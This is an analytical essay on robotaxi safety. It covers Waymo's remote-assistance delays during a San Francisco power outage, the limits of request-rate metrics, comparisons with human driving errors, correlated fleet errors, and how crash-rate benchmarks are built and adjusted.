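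Waymo's software correctly treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that they could go. Waymo had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

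Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account:

- **From noon.** Some signals were out, but the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- **About 5 p.m.** Confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections until a worker replied.
- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or recall them to their depots.

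Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as "stoppage events", the commission's term for stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo, which at first withheld the stoppage figures as confidential, points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of their 7,000 crossings without a two-minute wait.

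Slightly more requests than staff can handle are enough to cause such waits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 workers take 30 seconds over each request, and so answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, they can keep up. At 150, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for just over two minutes. On a normal day, requests come from unrelated situations, so the rate stays roughly steady. In a power cut, hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, and each car that waits in an intersection creates more confusion for the others. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to sort out if remote staff treat each car separately.

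The city found it just as hard to reach a person at Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which reached its call 40 minutes late, and another Waymo blocked a fire crew. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks busy staff left many more unrecorded.

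Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, because the cars had the correct rule and usually applied it, and Waymo could have removed the checks or added workers as its fleet grew.

A human driver who has passed three dark signals and a row of unlit shops concludes that the power is out, and is not puzzled by the fourth dark signal. Waymo's repair suggests that its software did not infer this, or did not rely on it. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The repair gives the cars the fact that a human driver would have worked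 out, and it should greatly reduce the number of requests in the next power cut.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The clearest known mistake by a remote worker happened in Austin in January 2026, when a worker in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus did not have its signals on. According to the NTSB, the morning was clear, the road was dry, and the stop arms were still out when the Waymo drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied.

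Markey asks in his report whether the worker had an American licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation is likely. Waymo's workers without American licences are in the Philippines. The bus's lights were flashing when the car requested help, so a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown them flashing. The worker may have misread the image, been in a hurry, or taken the passing traffic to mean that the bus was about to leave. The NTSB has not yet given a cause.

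The report makes a better point about the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is plausible when a person suggests a path, because the software can check the path against the objects its sensors detect. It is much less plausible when a person answers a question of fact. The car sent its question about the bus because its software had not determined the answer, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. A collision check would not have stopped the car either, because no other vehicle was in the way.

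It is unclear how common such mistakes are. Markey asked each company for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Waymo and May Mobility treated the answer as confidential. Only Motional stated plainly that it had had no such incidents.

### Two fleets with equal understanding

Marcus's inference about Cruise assumed that frequent requests reveal poor software. To test this, imagine two fleets with identical software, except that one has a stricter rule for when to ask. Each drives 10,000 miles and meets 1,000 ambiguous situations. In each situation the software forms a plan and estimates the probability that the plan is right. Suppose that the estimates are accurate:

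- In 800 situations it is 99% confident, and 8 of its plans are wrong.
- In 150 it is 90% confident, and 15 are wrong.
- In 50 it is 60% confident, and 20 are wrong.

The cautious fleet asks whenever its confidence is below 95%. The bold fleet asks only below 80%.

| | Cautious fleet | Bold fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 200 | 50 |
| Miles per request | 50 | 200 |
| Requests where the car's plan was wrong | 35 (17.5%) | 20 (40%) |
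| Wrong plans carried out without asking | 8 | 23 |
| All wrong plans | 43 | 43 |

The bold fleet appears four times as independent as the cautious one, but the two are equally good at interpreting traffic scenes, and the bold fleet makes nearly three times as many unassisted mistakes. A company trying to impress lawmakers could improve its request rate overnight by lowering the confidence its cars need to proceed without help, but this would make the streets more dangerous. The request rate also excludes mistakes that cars make without asking for help, such as driving into a flood.

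Asking more often is worthwhile only if the workers are reliable. The cautious fleet's 150 extra requests prevent 15 mistakes if every answer is right. If workers answered 10% of them wrongly, the 15 wrong answers would cancel the benefit. Each request also causes some delay, which was negligible until the power cut made it long.

Where the cars drive also distorts the rate. Suppose a fleet asks for help every five miles on city streets and every 100 miles on freeways. If it moves half its driving from city streets to freeways, its average improves from one request every five miles to one every 9.5, with no change in the software. A company that expands from wide suburban roads into an old city centre would see its average get worse.

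Robotaxis' requests for help are still informative, but sorting them by the knowledge needed to answer them would give a better picture than counting them. Almost any licensed driver could answer "Is this a school bus with active signals?" at a glance, while a request to check the back seat for litter has nothing to do with driving.

Markey asked companies for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan, but none supplied it. That figure would be close to a useful measure but still ambiguous, because a worker may replace a good plan or approve a bad one. It would be better to record what the car would have done without an answer, and have reviewers judge afterwards whether that plan was wrong. Motional's cars already send a plan with their requests. Waymo told the California commission that nobody can be sure the help was necessary without expert review of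 each stop, which is a good argument for reviewing a sample.

The share of requests in which the car's plan was wrong would separate real corrections from mere confirmations, but it also depends on the threshold for asking. In the table, the bold fleet's 40% looks worse than the cautious fleet's 17.5%, although the two understand equally well. Only the total of 43 wrong plans is the same for both. To find that total, reviewers would have to examine all the ambiguous situations, including those in which the car did not ask. Mistakes in those situations never reach a remote worker, so reviewers would have to look for them in the cars' ordinary driving records. They would also have to compare fleets on similar streets.

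## Whether human drivers make the same mistakes

Records of human driving can test the premise that a sober, attentive, licensed driver would almost never do what the car did. The premise is false, or at least badly overstated, for two of the best-known robotaxi errors, driving into floodwater and passing stopped school buses.

### Driving into floodwater

Floods killed 6,478 people in the contiguous United States between 1959 and 2019, according to *Analysis of Flood Fatalities in the United States, 1959–2019* (2021). The official records give the circumstances of only 59% of these deaths. Of those, 57.8% involved vehicles, which is about 2,200 known deaths, or 36 a year.

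Vehicles' share of flood deaths has been lower recently. They accounted for 34 of 145 deaths in 2024 (National Weather Service, 2025, *2024 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities*) and 66 of 230 in 2025 (National Weather Service, 2026, *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities*). But a single disaster can lower the share even if people drive no more carefully. In 2025, 42 people died while camping in Texas. In San Antonio, where a flood swept away an empty Waymo in 2026, floods reportedly killed 13 people in 2025, 11 of them while they were trying to drive through water (Dhingra, 2025, *Why Texas Leads the US in Flood Deaths*).

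Death counts leave out the drivers who enter floodwater and get through. In August 2015, Gissing, Haynes and colleagues watched a flooded back road in Australia for nearly two hours in daylight (*Motorist behaviour during the 2015 Shoalhaven floods*). A "road closed" sign stood on one side of the road, and a dry alternative route was available. Of 154 motorists, 84% passed the sign and drove into the water. One was driving a school bus full of children, and several were driving emergency vehicles with no apparent emergency.

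The water was slow and only 10 to 30 centimetres deep, so most of these drivers judged correctly that they could cross. But they had little margin, since 30 centimetres of still water can float a small car, according to Gissing and colleagues. The study shows that ordinary drivers readily enter floodwater, and the deaths show that some enter water as deep as that on the creek-side road in San Antonio, but neither shows how many would.

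Surveys suggest the Australian drivers were not unusual. In *The Flood-Related Behaviour of River Users in Australia*, 35.7% of 676 people said they had driven through floodwater. In another Australian survey, described by PreventionWeb, more than half had done so, and 68% of those had done it more than once. About two-thirds of the participants in *Why take the risk?* said they would stop and assess the water first, but 21% of that group still intended to drive through it.

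For human drivers, only flood deaths can be given as a rate per mile. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the 66 flood deaths in vehicles in 2025 amount to one per 50 billion miles. Waymo's cars have driven a little over 200 million miles. A fleet that drove into floods as often as people do would probably not have killed anyone yet, so Waymo's lack of flood deaths doesn't show whether its cars judge water better. It would be more useful to compare how often each drives into floodwater, but nobody counts this for human drivers.

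### Passing stopped school buses

The data on human drivers are much better for illegal passing of school buses, because American school bus drivers count the vehicles that pass them illegally on one day each year. In the 2025–26 count, 101,334 bus drivers recorded 56,024 illegal passings, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, ‘Still Too Many’*. Scaled up to all school bus drivers and a 180-day school year, that is about 38.4 million illegal passings a year.

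Human drivers illegally pass a bus about once every 86,000 miles (3.3 trillion miles divided by 38.4 million illegal passings). At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would illegally pass about 47 buses a week, averaged over the year. But the only public count of Waymo's violations, 23 in about five months, covers Austin alone, so the two rates can't be compared properly.

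The human estimate is also rough. The bus drivers are volunteers who count while driving, and the result depends on which states take part. OSPI's *School Buses Are Back* (2026) reports that Washington's 3,419 participants recorded 960 passings. That is 0.28 each, about half the national average of 0.55. The psychologist Michael Hout, quoted in School Transportation News, wants the survey to record legal stops too, because a count of violations is hard to interpret without them.

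Even after correcting for these problems, the figure of 38 million would still be large. Waymo evidently considered the comparison relevant, because its safety board reviewed how often people pass school buses, but it still decided on the December 2025 software recall.

### Closed lanes, wet concrete and bad directions

In a survey by AGC (2026), a contractors' association, and the software company HCSS, 60% of American highway contractors said at least one car had crashed into their work zones in the past year. The 703 respondents named distracted driving and phone use as the leading causes of crashes and intrusions (Roads & Bridges' *Work Zone Crash Fears Rise as Crews Point to Distracted Driving*, 2026). Among firms that had crashes, 27% reported injuries to workers, according to Construction Dive.

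These figures can't be used to calculate a rate per mile, because a large contractor may run dozens of sites. They also count only crashes, whereas Waymo reported no collisions when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. A human driver who drifted between the cones and out again without hitting anything would not be counted in the 60%.

People have also driven into wet concrete, as a Cruise car did in San Francisco:

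- In Iowa, a driver who ended up with the wheels half buried blamed the GPS (WHO Radio's *Driver Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete in Fort Dodge*, 2021).
- In Caledonia, Wisconsin, a visitor confused by the signs took a strip of fresh concrete for a turn lane, FOX6 News reports.
- In Milwaukee County, a motorist moved a "road closed" barrier out of the way and drove onto a newly poured ramp, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Wisconsin driver removes ‘road closed’ barrier; stuck in fresh concrete*.
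- In Germany, a 62-year-old pulled over to let a police car through and sank into the hard shoulder, which was not yet hard (DW's *Rock Solid Driving*, 2007).

The German driver's mistake resembles some of the robotaxis' errors, because the driver applied a sound rule about making way where it didn't fit, with a bad result. The four anecdotes disprove the claim that no human would make such mistakes, but they can't establish how often people do, and sober, attentive drivers may still almost never make them.

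The largest collection of similar human errors is *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017), which analysed 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices. Fifty-two people died in these incidents. One tourist drove across a beach into the Atlantic. Another driver went into a swamp and explained that "this was the road it told me to take". A third, told to turn right, turned onto a railway line in the dark and followed it for ten kilometres, escaping just before a train destroyed the car.

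Lin and colleagues could identify a technological cause for some of the incidents, and in 53% of those the device had missing or wrong information about a road, such as its surface or the height of a bridge. Waymo's map of the Phoenix alley had a similar gap. Of the drivers whose home area was known, 78% were outside it. A person with ordinary commonsense can evidently fail to use it when a machine gives directions in an unfamiliar place. Nobody knows how often this happens, because newspapers report the worst and strangest cases and an unknown number of others go unreported.

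### Fire crews and dragged pedestrians

Human drivers also block fire engines by double-parking on narrow streets or failing to pull over for a siren. San Francisco's incident forms can't be used to compare them with robotaxis, because the fire department was using the forms to document only robotaxis. The best direct evidence is one officer's account of a handful of motorists turning around at a single scene, the Silver Avenue fire.

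There also seems to be no usable rate for how often human drivers drag people. Police record hit-and-runs, but a count of those would include many drivers who fled without anyone under the car and miss drivers who dragged someone a short way and then stopped. Drivers who do drag a victim may be drunk, panicking or unaware that anyone is there, unlike the sober, attentive driver in the argument.

### Sorting the incidents

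The table sorts the main incidents into errors people make often, errors they make mostly when drunk, distracted or panicked, and errors people are not known to make.

| Incident | Do people do it? | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into floods in San Antonio and Atlanta | Often | Death records, roadside observation |
| Passing stopped school buses | Often | National one-day count |
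| Cruise's first impact with the pedestrian | Often, in the same situation | Reaction-time estimates |
| Dragging her afterwards | When panicked or drunk | Known cases, no rate |
| The fatal crash in Tempe | When distracted | Investigators' estimate |
| Running into a bus, a pole or a gate | When distracted | General experience, no rate |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Mostly when distracted | Contractor survey |
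| Driving into wet concrete | When confused or misdirected | Anecdotes |
| Driving over fire hoses | Probably when distracted | One officer's account |
| Waiting for a fire engine to turn off its lights | No known counterpart | None |
| Eight laps of a parking lot | No known counterpart | None |
| Empty cars honking at each other | No known counterpart | None |

Driving into wet concrete fits poorly in the middle of the table, because none of the four drivers who did it was reported to be drunk, distracted or panicked. It belongs there only if confusion and bad directions count as similar excuses.

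The top three rows don't meet the definition of a non-human error, so the argument from strange errors can't use them as they stand. The last three rows look like the best evidence for that argument, but they are also the least dangerous incidents. The finding of "no known counterpart" is also weaker than it sounds, because a lost driver who circles a parking lot eight times doesn't file a report or make the news, while a Waymo passenger with a phone does both.

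### The same act for different reasons

Sorting errors by behaviour can hide differences in their causes. Nim Kidd, who led Texas's emergency management agency in 2017, had earlier rescued many drivers from floods as a San Antonio firefighter. When the crews asked people why they had driven into the water, the most common answer was "I didn't know any other way to get to where I was going" (Concord Monitor, 2017). The San Antonio Waymo had a detailed map and no passenger to deliver. Tiredness, impatience and a wish to impress others can also affect whether people drive into a flood, but none of these applied to the car. A planner's penalty for delay slightly resembles impatience, but engineers choose its size.

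The difference matters most for errors in the middle of the table. A driver who hits a row of cones while texting knows what cones mean and would have stopped if they had looked up, so the error is a failure of performance rather than competence. If a robotaxi's sensors detected the cones and it drove between them anyway, inattention can't explain the error, and "people do it too" is a poor defence. That defence is stronger if the car's perception system missed the cones, because the car was in effect not looking.

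The same is true of school buses. Hout discusses drivers who look at a bus but fail to see it, whereas the Waymos in the recall had detected the bus but moved off too soon. The closer human equivalent is a driver who stops and then loses patience. The annual count doesn't separate these drivers from those who never stopped, so we can't tell from it how common they are.

### One error in many cars

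In November 2026, a Tesla driver filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, explains that the van had apparently parked in the lane and that a double solid line kept the cars from passing it. Many human drivers would wait there for a while too. But if each driver independently had a 20% chance of going around, the chance that all 23 would wait is 0.8²³, or about 0.6%. If the cars share software that treats the line as a barrier, all 23 are as likely to wait as one is.

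The two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix are a similar case, since two distracted people would be very unlikely to do so in succession. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that seven Waymos entered closed freeway lanes on a single day in May 2026, and that several got stuck at flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18.

Shared errors make a fleet's risk harder to predict, even if the average is the same. Suppose 100 cars come to a flooded street each stormy night, and each has a 2% chance of driving in. If the drivers err independently, the errors are scattered across the nights. In the extreme case of shared errors, all 100 cars handle the water correctly on 98% of nights and all drive in on the other 2%, perhaps because of how the light falls on the water.

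| | Independent drivers | Identical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average number driving in per night | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none do on a given night | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more do | Below 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance of no errors in 30 nights | Practically zero | 55% |

After 30 nights, a regulator watching the independent drivers would have seen about 60 errors, enough to estimate the risk fairly well. A regulator watching the identical cars would more likely than not have seen no errors. Otherwise, the regulator would have seen at least 100, and the risk would look much worse than it is.

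Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, because cars approach a hazard from different angles and in different traffic. If *n* cars each have a probability *p* of making an error, and the correlation between any two cars' errors is *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the cars always err together), the typical spread around the average is

standard deviation = √[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)]

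For the 100 cars, this gives a spread of 1.4 errors when *ρ* is 0 and 14 when it is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the spread to 4.6, more than twice the average of two. A bigger fleet doesn't help much when errors are correlated. With 10,000 independent drivers, the average is 200 errors and the spread is 14, or 7% of the average. With a correlation of 0.1, the spread is about 440, still more than twice the average.

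Waymo has not published enough information to estimate *ρ* for its cars. Human drivers are not fully independent either. In the Shoalhaven study, some motorists entered the water only after seeing another vehicle do it, and others turned back after seeing someone turn back. But drivers can copy only the vehicles they see, while a software release reaches every city where the fleet operates. Waymo estimated that every vehicle in the school bus recall had the defect.

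Shared software also makes errors easier to stop. Waymo could take its whole Bay Area service off the road before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving week (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026), which no city could do with its human drivers. Its school bus update reached every affected car in 12 days. By contrast, the estimated number of times human drivers illegally passed school buses fell by only 15% over two years, from 45.2 million to 38.4 million, while several states raised penalties and authorised cameras.

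## What crash rates count and what they leave out

Nobody counts how often human drivers enter floods or closed lanes, but police forces across the US record crashes that injure people. Waymo publishes data on its crashes and mileage, so crash rates can be compared. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table compares their crashes on city streets with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Some counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reports.

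| Outcome | Average human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a single-vehicle crash | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The top row is based on only three crashes, a count small enough for chance to affect the result. The true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

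The single-vehicle row is the most relevant to strange errors because it includes crashes into poles and walls. These crashes injure people far less often when Waymo's software is driving than when a human is, although Waymo's recalls over poles, gates and chains were for real defects.

### Other studies of Waymo's record

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo wrote the best-known peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's current figures use the same method on more miles, so they don't independently confirm the study's results.

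Insurance claims provide a check on crash rates that doesn't depend on anybody calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of liability claims by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers in general and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving recent models, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage. People usually claim against whoever they think is responsible, so these figures also reflect fault better than a count of all crashes does.

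*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough independent study. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Because federal reports included incidents as trivial as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all the companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo had 64 such crashes over 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The study still depends on Waymo for its mileage and crash descriptions.

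*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could produce the same pattern by causing driverless cars to be hit more often, but Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. That difference is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the abrupt-braking explanation.

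### How the human benchmark works

Waymo starts from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where it says it has driven too little for a comparison. It then makes three choices that affect the result.

A robotaxi company's records cover only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

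**Place.** Dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so Waymo weights each area's human crash rate by the share of its own miles there:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose, for illustration, that people have six crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. But if Waymo does 80% of its driving there, the benchmark is 5.2, the average people would have with that mix of driving.

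NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the recorded injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

The weighting by place probably explains much of the disagreement over San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, which covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and isn't weighted toward the streets where Waymos drive. They estimate that Waymo has about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo estimates 90%. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because its cars spent those years mostly in the city, but it needs accurate estimates of how much people drive in small areas. Neither method adjusts for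 the time of day.

### How far the advantage could shrink

The most important dispute is over which human drivers to compare driverless cars with. The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues call this average a legitimate benchmark for how people actually drive, rather than how well they could, but warn that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". The standard in the argument from strange errors is a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

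A separate problem is that a crash involving an empty robotaxi has fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car, and six of those caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much empty cars reduce injuries.

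The table below applies three cumulative adjustments, each of which makes Waymo's record look worse. The halved crash rate for attentive drivers is an assumption.

| Adjustment | Human injury crashes | Waymo's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published figures | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Ignore unreported human crashes | 696 | 183 | −74% |
| Assume empty cars' crashes injure people as often as occupied cars' | 696 | 254 | −64% |
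| Assume attentive drivers have half the average rate | 348 | 254 | −27% |

Leaving out unreported human crashes is too harsh on Waymo, since people fail to report many of them. Even then, Waymo's crash rate is lower in every row. Waymo looks clearly safer than the average driver, but its advantage over a sober, attentive one could be much smaller than 82%.

Empty driving also adds traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If each mile with a passenger requires about two miles of driving, Waymo has roughly 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles. That is still 64% below the human benchmark of 3.77, and the comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because human taxis also drive without passengers.

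Statistical adjustment can't fix some limits of the crash figures. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the five Waymo cities in the comparison gets much snow. The figures also combine several years of software versions, so a bad recent release would barely change them.

### Other fleets

There is very little evidence about companies other than Waymo. They must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far they drive, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that their crash rates can't be known without mileage. Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes in 2021–2024 that met the strictest definition of driverless operation were Waymo's. The general claim that "driverless cars are safer" therefore applies mostly to Waymo.

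In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover calculated early crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles, while Cruise had 58.6 under one permit and 63.9 under another. Human Uber drivers had 15.5 per million miles, but that comparison is shaky because driverless-car companies must report minor bumps that a person might not. The comparison between Waymo and Cruise is sounder because both operated in the same city under the same reporting rules. The driverless rates come from less than two million miles in total.

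Tesla publishes crash statistics for its driver-assistance software. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that Tesla compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with a much broader group, crashes nationwide in which a vehicle needed towing. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with all cars on American roads. Both comparisons make Tesla's cars look safer, and the figures don't show how the cars perform without human supervision.

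### Why deaths are harder to compare

Americans have had between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). These crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could drive many miles without one.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If it drives *n* hundred million miles, it should have 1.2 × *n* deaths on average. When events are rare and independent, the chance of having none at all is

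P(no deaths) = e^(−1.2 × *n*)

To show at 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than people, this chance must be no more than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 1.2 × *n* must be at least 3, and *n* must be at least 2.5. The fleet therefore needs to drive 250 million miles without a death. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the required distance is always about 3 divided by the death rate.

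Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test of driving 250 million miles without a death. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none.

Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but it does not have a clean record. At least two fatal crashes in 2025 involved its driverless cars:

- In January, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo. A person in one of the other vehicles died.
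- In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

Neither crash seems to have been the Waymo's fault. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but that death does not belong on the list because the car had an operator at the wheel.

With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, and the distance needed rises to about 525 million miles, roughly twice what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

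The result also depends on how one counts crashes. The national rate counts each fatal crash once, however many vehicles were in it, while Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Teoh and colleagues give a better match. In the cities they studied, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had only the two, the chance of a number that low by luck alone is about 6%. This is encouraging but just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash would raise the chance to 15%. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a significant result on deaths.

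### Which strange errors are in the count

Waymo's injury rate includes some of the strange errors that have made the news, but most of them fall outside it.

| Incident | In federal crash reports? | In an injury rate? |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits and drags a pedestrian | Yes | Yes, as one crash |
| A robotaxi hits a pole and nobody is hurt | Yes, if the damage is large enough | No |
| Two other cars collide while avoiding a stopped robotaxi | Sometimes | No |
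| A robotaxi enters a closed lane without a collision | No | No |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | No | No |
| A robotaxi blocks an ambulance | No | No |

Even the dragging in the Cruise collision barely affects crash rates. They count each crash once, by its worst injury, so the collision would have counted as one injury crash even if the car had stayed where it was after the first impact. Driving on could at most have moved it into a more severe category.

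Waymo leaves out collisions that involved no contact with its cars because police records leave them out for human drivers too. This makes the comparison fair, but it also omits crashes that a Waymo might cause by stopping unexpectedly without being hit. If another driver hits the stopped Waymo, the crash counts.

Critics and carmakers agree that the federal data are inadequate but want different remedies. Senator Markey's office asks NHTSA to collect mileage, traffic violations, unplanned stops and interference with emergency crews. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, says the data do not meet the standards for "valid statistical comparison" and wants companies to report fewer minor crashes.

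Some uncounted incidents, such as entering a closed lane, are near misses. If this is as dangerous as it looks, cars that do it will eventually hurt road workers. Those injuries will appear in crash reports, but not in Waymo's published percentages as long as those exclude freeways. Blocking an ambulance can harm a patient who is nowhere near the car, and the crash rate will not include that harm however many miles the cars drive.

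### How much uncounted harm would cancel the saving

By Waymo's figures, its cars avoided 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 271.3 million miles, or about one every five million miles. At four million miles a week, the fleet avoids roughly 0.8 such crashes a week.

If each delay to an emergency crew has some chance of causing a death or serious injury, the number of delays a week that would cancel the saving is 0.8 divided by that chance.

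| Chance that a delay causes serious harm | Delays a week that cancel the saving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 800 |
| 1 in 100 | About 80 |
| 1 in 10 | About 8 |

The top two rows are more realistic than the bottom one because many of the recorded delays were short and many of the calls were minor. Eighty delays a week across the fleet would require far more incidents than fire departments have reported on ordinary days, although San Francisco identified 42 incidents of various kinds in ten hours during its power cut.

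The threshold is lower if most of the harmed patients die, since most people in serious crashes survive. If one death counts as five serious injuries, the threshold falls from 80 delays to 16, which a fleet in several cities could conceivably cause. The measured saving is probably larger than the uncounted harm, but nobody has collected the figures to prove it.

The same arithmetic is more reassuring for closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported 24 entries into such lanes in 2026. If each had carried a 10% chance of killing or seriously injuring a worker, which seems high, the expected number of such crashes would be 2.4, compared with 55 avoided.

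### A good average and a particular victim

Many people on both sides of the robotaxi debate accept that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they disagree about what follows from this.

Some people think crash rates settle the matter. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed Waymo's data from nearly 100 million miles and found 91% fewer serious crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) calls this a compelling case for a public health breakthrough. Jonathan Adkins leads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), Waymo's partner in training emergency responders. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

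The moral case for this position is that someone a human driver would have injured matters as much as someone a robotaxi injures in some bizarre way. People who are spared an injury don't know it, so nobody campaigns for them. At the rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have about 31 more injury crashes than its cars over ten million miles, including two serious ones.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving. Under existing law, a human driver who runs a red light and injures someone can't escape liability by pointing to thirty years without a crash. Koopman and Widen would apply the same duty of care to a computer driver and hold the manufacturer responsible. By that standard, driving on with a pedestrian under the car is negligent no matter how many other pedestrians the fleet has avoided hitting.

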